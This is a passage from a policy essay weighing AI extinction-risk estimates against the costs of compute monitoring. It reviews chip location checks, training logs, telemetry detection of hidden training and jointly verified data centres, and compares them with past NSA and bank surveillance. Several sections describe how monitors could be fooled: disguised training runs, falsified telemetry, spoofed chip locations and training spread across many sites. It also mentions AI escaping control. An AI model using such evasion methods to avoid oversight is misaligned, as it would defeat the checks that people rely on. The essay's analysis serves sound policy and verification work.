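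Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the high estimates are inflated, because people often enter AI research believing the technology will change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Grace disputes part of this in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. The invitation did not mention risk, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. This does not show that the forecasts are accurate, and Grace sees little reason to consider them highly reliable.

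In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute later reviewed the first 38 questions to be settled from its 2022 tournament. Accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-term risk, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who must use such forecasts should prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening by then, compared with the experts' 8.6 per cent. They may not have underestimated AI's danger as well, but their record on its abilities is hardly a reason to favour their lower estimates of risk.

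In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander had already criticized a related argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who held that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that society should press on. Alexander replied that deep uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured to hear that no such ship had ever killed anyone. A person can also pick past cases to support either answer. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, but more intelligent human species have, by Alexander's account, always replaced their predecessors.

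Narayanan and Kapoor also use an alien example. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would rightly demand evidence. In Alexander's example, astronomers have seen a ship. AI falls between the two cases. Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, so the danger has some basis, but nobody can observe what such a system would do. Alexander is right that the lack of a reliable estimate does not make p zero. But he does not show that p is high, and his own figure of 33 per cent is a judgement, like everyone else's.

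Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive on political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company can bet its own money on a forecaster's hunch, but a government that bans open-weight models has to explain the ban to the people who lose by it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable and complements other ways of thinking about policy. That is a reasonable defence of making forecasts, but an openly stated guess is not a good enough reason to give a citizen who objects to a search.

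Grace points out that declining to act also relies on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, r in the formula is negative and no value of p could justify the restriction. A reader asked how they could be confident of this when the subject was so uncertain. The question is fair, because their doubts about forecasting also apply to forecasts of a policy's effects.

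They advise choosing policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The formula helps to identify such policies, because a disagreement about p matters only when a measure's threshold lies inside the disputed range. If serious estimates of the risk of extinction run from 0.4 to 10 per cent, a measure with a threshold of 0.25 per cent is justified on every estimate, and one with a threshold of 42.5 per cent on none. For a measure with a threshold of 4.25 per cent, the answer depends on which estimate a government believes, and lowering q may bring agreement much sooner than trying to settle p.

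### Small probabilities and vast losses

If L is large enough, even a very small probability seems to justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. They object that counting every human who might ever live leads to the same kind of conclusion about AI. They think even a 1 per cent risk to billions of living people would support drastic policies, so they insist that the probability estimate have a sound basis.

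The problem is less severe once the calculation includes tyranny, because a permanent tyranny would also destroy most of the future. If L is a billion times larger, so is T. The ordinary cost C becomes negligible, but the threshold only falls from 4.25 to 4 per cent. Someone who uses the size of the future to dismiss worries about privacy and money must still account for the added risk of dictatorship. A critic could also use a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent tyranny to oppose any regulation, so the wager gives no guidance, because it forbids both regulating and not regulating.

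The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because regulation brings risks of its own. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed a narrower "catastrophic harm precautionary principle". Under this principle, regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes, even when those are improbable or their probability is unknown. They may pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid such an outcome, as a household does when it buys fire insurance. But they must also consider what a precaution costs and whether it could cause a catastrophe itself.

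Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein sees a limited place for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For compute monitoring, the choice under maximin depends entirely on whether tyranny is worse than extinction. With T at 0.8, extinction is worse, so maximin favours control. If tyranny could be worse than no future at all, as thedavidsj thinks, T exceeds 1 and maximin favours not controlling the chips. Even rough probabilities are a better guide, because under maximin the choice would reverse as T passed from 0.99 to 1.01, however unlikely either outcome was.

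Sunstein's insurance comparison is more useful. It supports paying extra for protection that carries little danger of its own, such as vaccine factories, secure data centres and research on verification. It offers much less support for an off switch, because buying home insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas an off switch could help cause a different kind of disaster.

### Whether a milder measure would do

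A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than a milder one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a registry with customer checks and company audits would remove 15 per cent of the danger, with an ordinary cost of 0.0003 and a one-in-a-thousand risk of tyranny. A harsher scheme, with reading of contents and remote switches, would remove 20 per cent at the costs in the first example. Compared with doing nothing, the harsh scheme is worth adopting once p exceeds 4.25 per cent. Compared with the mild scheme, it removes only another 5 per cent of the danger and adds 0.0074 to the cost, so it is worth adopting only once p exceeds 14.8 per cent. A government that compared the harsh scheme only with doing nothing would wrongly adopt it when p was between those two thresholds.

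Saeri and colleagues provide the best available evidence that milder measures could remove much of the risk. The experts they consulted thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts would cut the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by nearly half, leaving 12 per cent for a harsh measure to reduce. They expected a larger reduction for competition between developers, from almost 17 per cent to 7. The evidence is rough because the researchers left the efforts undefined to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have pictured better testing and another a licence for every large data centre.

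Many courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction on rights is justified. A judge asks whether the restriction has a basis in law and a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well. The judge then weighs the benefit against the harm to rights. A less intrusive measure rules out the harsher one only if it works as well. A registry that removed 15 per cent of the danger would therefore not rule out a more intrusive scheme that removed 20 per cent, and the judge would have to decide in the final weighing whether the extra protection justified the greater intrusion.

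The European Union's Court of Justice has applied the test to surveillance of whole populations. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their contents, for six months to two years. The judges accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the law covered practically everybody, including people with no link to crime, and set no adequate limits on officials' access. A rule that made every AI provider keep logs of its users would face the same objection, but a registry of large clusters would expose only the clusters' owners.

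European law also protects the "essence" of each right, which no public benefit can outweigh. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities general access to the contents of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. Under the formula, by contrast, a high enough p can justify anything. Reading every chatbot user's queries would probably violate the essence of the right, even if officials believed that it would reduce the risk of extinction. The court has never had to apply this rule to a threat to all of humanity, and judges who believed in such a threat might look for a way around the rule.

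A high risk is still a good reason for strict rules. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, most established risk-management systems would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require countermeasures. Its examples of dangers managed this way include air accidents and nuclear meltdowns. In those industries, the duties fall mainly on the companies that create the danger. The comparison therefore supports compulsory safety tests for AI developers much better than it supports surveillance of the people who use their models.

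### Acting now or waiting for a trigger

A government could prepare now for stronger measures and agree in advance on what event or finding would trigger them. It would then not have to choose once and for all between strict control and none. If the danger never appeared, the public would be spared most of the burden of those measures.

The value of waiting depends on how likely the danger is and how reliably a warning would come. Suppose advanced AI has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, and catastrophe follows half the time if it is. The overall risk is 5 per cent, just above the first example's threshold, so acting at once produces a small net benefit. If there were no false alarms, a government that waited would impose the controls only in the one case in ten where the danger was real. Waiting would then be better as long as the warning came in time in at least about a quarter of the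 dangerous cases. But if the chance that AI is dangerous were 1 in 2, for an overall risk of 25 per cent, the warning would have to come in time more than nine times in ten. So the more likely people think it is that AI is dangerous, the more reason they have to distrust triggers.

Alexander defends Plan A partly on these grounds. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan soon, and that in the planners' own scenario it becomes politically thinkable only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is too obvious to ignore. Until then he favours "low-risk, reversible steps" that would make decisive action possible later.

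The scientist Michael Nielsen notes that people have usually let inventors proceed and dealt with problems as they arose. This worked badly for asbestos and leaded petrol, but he thinks that for each such failure there were thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects the approach to keep working for AI in the short term. It becomes much harder to defend if superintelligence can quickly find a cheap way to kill most of humanity, since society might get no chance to learn from a first disaster. Nielsen also describes researchers who acted before any disaster. They had been interested in building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, but publicly abandoned the work after concluding that such organisms might evade immune defences and cause mass extinctions. Nobody had to monitor the public to stop them, but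 theirs was a small field giving up a project with little commercial value.

A smaller AI disaster might serve as a trigger for heavy-handed measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts think it equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035. It would get politicians' attention, but it might lead them to focus on the wrong danger. The panel most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and neither would show whether a superintelligent system was about to escape control. The worst disaster might also come before any smaller one.

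Governments could instead tie the trigger to what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of such milestones more useful than forecasts of extinction, but they warn that the definitions can mislead. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy. A trigger based on the mathematical Olympiad would have been met in 2025, years before most forecasters expected and with no sign of an approaching catastrophe. A vaguer trigger, such as "loss of control", would leave the decision to whoever interpreted the words, possibly an official who wanted the powers it would grant.

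In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the European court set conditions that could limit such discretion. Governments may order general retention of communications records when there is a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, though governments can renew it if the threat continues, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Under a similar law on AI, outside evaluators could report that a trigger had been met, a judge would have to confirm it, and the powers would end after six months unless the legislature voted to renew them. These safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse, but each takes time, and a project that is improving itself might need only weeks.

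Governments can act fairly fast against a model that is already on sale, as the United States did with Claude Fable, because they know which company to order and can expect it to obey. Finding hidden chips would take much longer if nobody had kept records of where they went.

Each preparation should therefore be considered separately. Records of large chip sales are hard to reconstruct later and reveal little about the public, so there is a good case for starting them early. Research on verification can also begin at once. A power to read users' conversations needs much less preparation, because companies already hold many of the records, so legislators can leave it out until someone shows a need for it. Remote off switches are the hardest case. A government that waited for the trigger would not have them in time, but one that prepared them early would for years hold a power to halt other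 people's computing that nobody had shown to be necessary.

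## How narrow monitoring can be made

The harm monitoring does depends largely on what officials see besides what they are looking for. If a technique could reveal only dangerous AI development, most privacy objections to it would disappear. thedavidsj, who fears that strong chip controls could lead to tyranny, believes no such technique exists.

### The comparison with uranium

thedavidsj argues that uranium is unusually easy to control, in reply to people who want tight control of AI chips and often point out that governments already control uranium without becoming police states. In large quantities, uranium has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors who track uranium to a power station don't need to monitor the people and industries that use the electricity. AI chips are more like electricity than uranium because the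 chip itself is the general-purpose technology, so an authority that wanted to control what people do with chips would have to monitor the users.

Uranium inspectors also have a single number to measure. Most nuclear power stations use fuel in which 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. They can check this percentage without learning anything about the factory that will use the power. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of operations in a training run, which is a much rougher guide to danger.

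thedavidsj then makes a technical claim, that there is "no known technical means" of picking out only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy and freedom. He spent months looking for one before concluding that there was probably none to find, and he sees no meaningful precedent in the history of computing. His opinion carries some weight because he is an expert on the workloads involved in training and inference.

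The claim is very plausible for dangerous requests to a finished model. Requests for help designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen put almost the same load on a chip, and nobody can tell them apart unless a person or software reads them. The claim is less plausible for large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An authority might be able to learn where those chips are, whether they are training a model and how large the run is without opening anyone's files.

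Location checks already run on more than 100,000 chips. Software that recognises AI training from a chip's power use and temperature exists as a research prototype. More ambitious schemes, which would prove facts about a computing job while keeping its contents secret, are still mostly designs.

### Location checks by signal delay

A delay check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key to show which chip is answering, and the server times the exchange. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes that long, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network also causes delay.

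With chip location verification, the authority learns roughly where a chip is but nothing about the job it is running. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s and that it can keep a chip's exact position private.

Smuggling is the main reason for interest in these checks. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of finding such chips, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, described the results to Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only delay checks and physical inspections passed all four tests. Video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory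 software, satellite positioning and guesses based on a chip's network connections all fell short on security, and some had other faults.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up delay checks and running them for several years would cost under $1 million, which is about the price of 32 H100s.

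Location checks have serious limits. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays CSET's findings from the website Tech Times. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so a banned customer on another continent could be using one in a permitted building. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to fake a chip's location.

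One weakness is that the server trusts whoever holds the chip's secret key, which someone with physical access to the chip might copy. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be identified by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

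Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay checks are also of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar would use them as a first check and send an inspector only when something looked wrong. Exporters could also compare a customer's stated purpose for the chips with its public business records. This test is crude, but it needs no access to the customer's machines.

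On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors, so the many older chips already abroad may need other checks.

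Fleet Intelligence is less narrow than a delay check alone. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it also uses server telemetry (a stream of readings about how a machine is working). Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits, but does not say in its announcement whether officials would see the data at other times.

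Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, from May 2025, argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the first objection. The second still holds, because a chip in a Singapore server could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Delay checks can make a chip registry, or the audits in the Chip Security Act, more reliable. Because these checks reveal so little, they protect users' privacy well but cannot find a dangerous project on chips that are where they should be.

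### Shavit's plan to log training and check it later

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to check what AI chips had been used for without watching them continuously. The plan aimed to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of chips to break agreed rules on training, but it would not monitor consumer devices and would keep developers' models, data and settings confidential.

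The plan has three parts. First, software built into each AI chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory and store a short code calculated from it. The code reveals practically nothing about the model, but any change to the model would change the code. Second, the developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages. Third, governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect many chips that took no snapshots.

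An inspector would later choose some chips at random and read their codes. The developer would have to produce the training record that explained each code. To test the record, the inspector would rerun a few short stretches of the training and check whether they led from one saved copy of the model to the next. The numbers need not match exactly, since chips do not always round their calculations in the same way.

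The plan can work with few inspections because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and someone uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checked 500 chips at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000, and the other 99,500 chips would need no visit that year. Someone who used only ten chips would probably escape detection, but that is too few to train a leading model.

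Developers would still have to let someone rerun part of their training, which would expose some code and data. Shavit proposed doing this in a data centre that both the developer and the inspector trust. thedavidsj writes that he once shared Shavit's hope for a mechanism that would find the risky uses and leave the rest private, but gave it up.

Nobody has built the full system. It would need secure software on every relevant chip and a reliable way to check training records. It was designed for a period when the size of a training run seemed the best sign of danger. Later proposals have kept its main idea, that the operator commits to a record and inspectors then test a small part of it.

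### Recognising training from power and temperature

To answer a question, a model passes the text through its network once. Training also requires working backwards through the network to calculate how each internal number should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

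In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could use such differences to recognise training. They took nine readings from each chip once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the speed of data passing in and out. Nvidia's chips already provide these readings, and collecting them does not slow the chips down. Reading much more detailed counters instead makes jobs take at least 13 times as long.

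The pair collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight of the most powerful processors. Of these runs, 867 trained an AI model, 352 used one to produce answers, and 185 did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or simulating physics. Almost half of the training runs were deliberately disguised. The software then learned to sort short stretches of readings into training and everything else.

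It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent of the time on chip models that were new to it. That matters because a regulator could not collect examples from every new chip before it went on sale.

In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari tried to fool the software. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the software to recognise them. In the last round, the people designing the disguises could study the software's inner workings. The software then caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the disguised training of kinds it had not learned to recognise. When training was spread over several chips in a server, which is closer to how companies build large models, it caught at least 99.6 per cent.

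Checking many chips may not make up for a 43 per cent detection rate, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A disguise that works on one chip will probably work on the next. If the errors were independent, ten checks would miss a hidden run less than once in 200 times. The experiments were also small, using about 117 chip-hours in total, whereas a leading model takes tens of millions. Some larger-scale evidence comes from Microsoft's cloud, where researchers found systematic differences in power use between training and inference.

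The accuracy figures also assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the machines could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari want tamper-resistant hardware to take the readings, a digital signature to protect them on their way to the inspector, and a way to prove that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Until engineers build this combination, the method is better suited to a cloud provider that watches its own customers than to a government that distrusts the operator. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty against superintelligence, and the treaty would need a method of this kind.

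Telemetry leaves the most sensitive material private, since the software never reads the model, the training data or what users type. It does reveal how heavily each customer is using their chips from second to second, and whether they are training. Physical readings can also reveal more than people expect. In 2022, researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Readings taken once a second are much coarser, but they might still reveal more than chip use and training.

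False alarms are a bigger threat to privacy. The software mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so a check of 100,000 innocent jobs would flag about 3,000. An authority can reduce the number by demanding stronger evidence before it flags a job, but it would then miss more hidden training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer extra false alarms to missed runs. Someone would have to investigate those alarms, and if that meant opening the customer's code, a method that respects privacy would regularly lead to intrusive inspections.

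These results refute part of thedavidsj's claim. Software can reliably tell one broad kind of computing from another without reading its contents, even when people try to disguise what they are running. But the software detects training, and most training is harmless. It would also flag a hospital training a model to read scans. To find the runs that might be dangerous, an authority has to add a size threshold and ask questions only when training uses thousands of chips for weeks. Few organisations do that, and regulators already know most of them, so monitoring runs of this size could be fairly narrow.

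### A jointly verified data centre

Checking compliance with a rule that covers more than the size of a training run requires some access to the run's contents. For example, two governments might agree not to train models to design weapons or to improve themselves. Neither could tell from telemetry whether the other was keeping the promise, and neither would want to show the other its code.

Researchers at Oxford University have proposed a scheme to try to solve this problem with two kinds of equipment. Narrow-purpose hardware would collect evidence at the monitored data centre. A device that does only one job can be simple enough for both countries to examine thoroughly, which is hardly possible with a modern AI chip. A second data centre, verified by both countries, would run privacy-preserving computations on the evidence. These produce an agreed answer, such as whether a run stayed within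 a limit, without revealing the information behind it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how checks could work in such a building. The operator declares what each job was, and the verifier reruns parts of some jobs in the trusted building. If the results match the declaration, the verifier counts those chip-hours as explained. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours would not be enough for a forbidden run. The verifier can confirm the declaration without having to learn what was in the jobs.

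This comes closest to what thedavidsj was looking for, since officials can get an answer to a question about contents without seeing them. It also requires the most trust in a single place. If the verifier reruns a job that served the public, users' questions have to enter the building, even if encrypted. An intruder could steal material from many companies at once.

Each country would therefore want assurance that nobody had hidden a weakness in the building's chips, which is hard to get because dozens of firms help make an advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart think that several layers of ordinary security might be enough, but that mutual confidence in the hardware could take years of joint work. Some engineers have proposed designs meant to avoid this problem, in which no digital part needs both sides' trust, but these haven't been built either.

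Another possibility is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, but Rahman and Tajdari still call for such hardware to be developed.

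### Limiting connections instead of watching

An authority can avoid some monitoring by making dangerous work difficult. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could still carry a model's questions and answers, which are only text. But it would hold up training a large model across groups, because the chips would have to constantly exchange long lists of numbers. Inspectors would examine cables and switches without needing to see the code.

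For a customer who only wants to use AI models, this is probably the least intrusive method. It burdens companies that want to do lawful training, because it stops large training runs of every kind. How strict it is depends on the size of the group. At 40 per cent efficiency, 128 H100s would take about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold. They would reach 10²⁴, where the draft treaty's ban begins, in a little over seven months. A government that wanted to enforce the treaty would need smaller groups or additional checks.

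Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. Some existing chips already suit inference much better than training. It may be impossible to make one that a determined government could not adapt for training, and designing and testing it would take at least two years. Such chips could still work well for domestic regulation, since companies have fewer resources than states and more employees who might report a violation.

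### Why narrow monitoring may spread

All these methods work best when dangerous AI requires a very large amount of compute in one place. Scher and Thiergart expect that to become less true. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together these would cut the cost of a given ability almost fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needed $3 billion worth of chips today would need about $13 million worth in four years.

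Developers can also spread training over several sites. Most large runs now use one data centre or a few, because that is easiest, but Google has already trained models across multiple sites, and researchers keep reducing how much data the sites must exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a run needing 100,000 H100s might one day use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if that cost 30 per cent more, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal the site.

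The two trends compound. The table extrapolates from a dangerous ability that needs 100,000 H100s today, using only the estimate for algorithms. The trend could slow down, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

| Years from now | H100s needed in total | H100s at each of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 560 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 6 | 140 | 7 |

At first, an authority trying to find every such site would have to monitor a few dozen large companies and governments. After two years it would also have to monitor many medium-sized firms, and after four years university departments. By the sixth year, each site would need fewer chips than a single standard AI server holds, so the authority would have to monitor anyone with a server.

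If only the most capable models of the day are dangerous, officials could raise the compute threshold as the technology advances and keep monitoring the same few companies. But if an ability is dangerous once it reaches a fixed level, monitoring would have to expand every year or gradually stop working.

Inference is another reason for monitoring to spread. Longer reasoning can make up for less training, and Scher and Thiergart think that running existing models will probably be a substantial risk in itself at times. To control that risk, an authority would have to know about every copy of a model. Their most promising answer is to secure the model's weights so well that they never leave a few data centres, and then watch those data centres closely. But watching inference closely means watching what users ask. People can also already run small models on a laptop, outside any data centre,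 and Scher and Thiergart write that such computers might need monitoring too if small models became dangerous.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Developers already train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and during much of that training the chips generate text, just as they do when serving customers. If future models learned continuously while people used them, nearly every job would involve some training. Software like Rahman and Tajdari's would then have much less difference to detect, even if nobody tried to evade it.

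Monitoring would reach home computers last. Plan A estimates that a frontier model would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which suggests that home computers can safely be ignored for now. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice any large-scale attempt to pool consumer hardware. But they warn that if people learned to combine gaming chips for an effective training run, the countermeasures could cause major privacy problems.

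Governments could keep monitoring narrow by tracking AI chips rather than data centres in general. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data centre would intrude on banks, shops and government departments that had no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest helping universities and small companies move their chips into large shared data centres, perhaps with tax incentives or cheap access to better machines. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but the owners would lose the privacy of keeping the chips in their own buildings.

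Scher and Thiergart do not know how much compute governments will eventually have to monitor. If things go well, watching the 50 largest data centres in the world might be enough, but they think it more likely that monitoring will need to cover much more over time. They accept that this could infringe on privacy, and that rerunning people's computing jobs is much more intrusive than a security camera. They write that governments should weigh these intrusions against the danger, but that the danger is "likely an overwhelming consideration in most cases."

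That judgement is easiest to accept for the 50 largest data centres, where the burden would fall on a few rich companies and the models might threaten everyone. It is much less convincing for smaller holdings, because each extension of monitoring would expose many more people, most of whom would own too few chips to do serious harm alone. Yet if algorithms had improved as the table assumes, an authority that watched only the largest sites would miss nearly every place where someone could produce the dangerous ability. Officials would then have a strong argument for lowering the threshold, the same one that had persuaded the public to accept monitoring.

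## Whether surveillance powers stay within their purpose

A monitoring law that starts out narrow can be broad twenty years later. Four older programmes, covering phone records, bank customers, wiretaps and nuclear material, provide some evidence of when that happens and how much such monitoring achieves.

### Phone records after September 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, citing the danger of terrorists inside the country whom investigators did not yet know about. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The NSA collected the date, time, length and phone numbers of nearly every call handled by certain companies, but not what anyone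 said. It kept the records for five years.

The rules for searching the phone records looked strict but allowed broad searches. Before a search, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that a number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and a third round of contacts. If each person had called 100 others, a single search could return about a million numbers.

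The Board saw no evidence of bad faith or significant deliberate misuse. It also saw very little benefit, and could not identify one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

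Officials had stretched the law much further than the rules for using the database. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that this allowed the daily collection of everyone's call records for another agency, the NSA. The Board concluded that it did not, though two of the five members disagreed. If a treaty or statute let inspectors demand whatever was "relevant" to finding secret AI training, officials could stretch it in the same way.

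Several bodies were supposed to prevent this. The president reauthorised the collection every 30 to 45 days until 2006, and a secret court then renewed it about every 90 days. The court heard only from the government. Its first written opinion explaining why the programme was lawful came in August 2013, two months after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The Board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012.

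In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies then kept the records and searched them for numbers the court had approved. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019, after receiving records it had no right to, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

### Fifty years of bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial businesses to report on their customers, to help the government catch money launderers, tax evaders and, more recently, terrorists. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason. It must also report transactions that look suspicious. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that holds the data, received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year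 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted about 167 million filed over ten years. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's main portal.

The reports are still useful to people who are already investigating someone. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject had at least one report on file. Only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report, usually one of suspicious activity. About 1 per cent began with a cash report, although cash reports make up three-quarters of all filings. GAO's audit *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that more than 72 per cent of investigators,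 analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies had used the reports over four years.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) argues from such figures that Congress should repeal the Act. If the data mostly helps after investigators have noticed a crime, they can ask a judge for a warrant instead. This is a strong argument against routine cash reports but a weaker one against suspicious activity reports, because investigators can't seek a warrant for a crime that only the bank has noticed.

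The cost is uncertain. Anthony uses a figure of $59 billion a year, which comes from a company that sells compliance products. GAO's 2020 audit of 11 banks found direct costs of $14,000 to $21 million each in 2018. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1 per cent at the three largest.

Meanwhile, Congress and the Treasury have expanded the programme to cover new kinds of business, such as casinos, and more details about each customer. FinCEN now uses the data against drug cartels, Iranian oil smuggling and the sexual blackmail of children. Many people would support each of these uses, which is largely why the programme could expand. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) accused federal agencies of working with banks to obtain customers' private information, often without legal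 process. The report is partisan, but the wide access is not in dispute, since 464 agencies could search the database in 2025.

### Alexander's comparison with bank checks

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that people who accept these checks have little reason to fear rules for AI chips. He writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He finds it bizarre that people take this for granted but see a requirement to keep chips in secure data centres as dictatorship.

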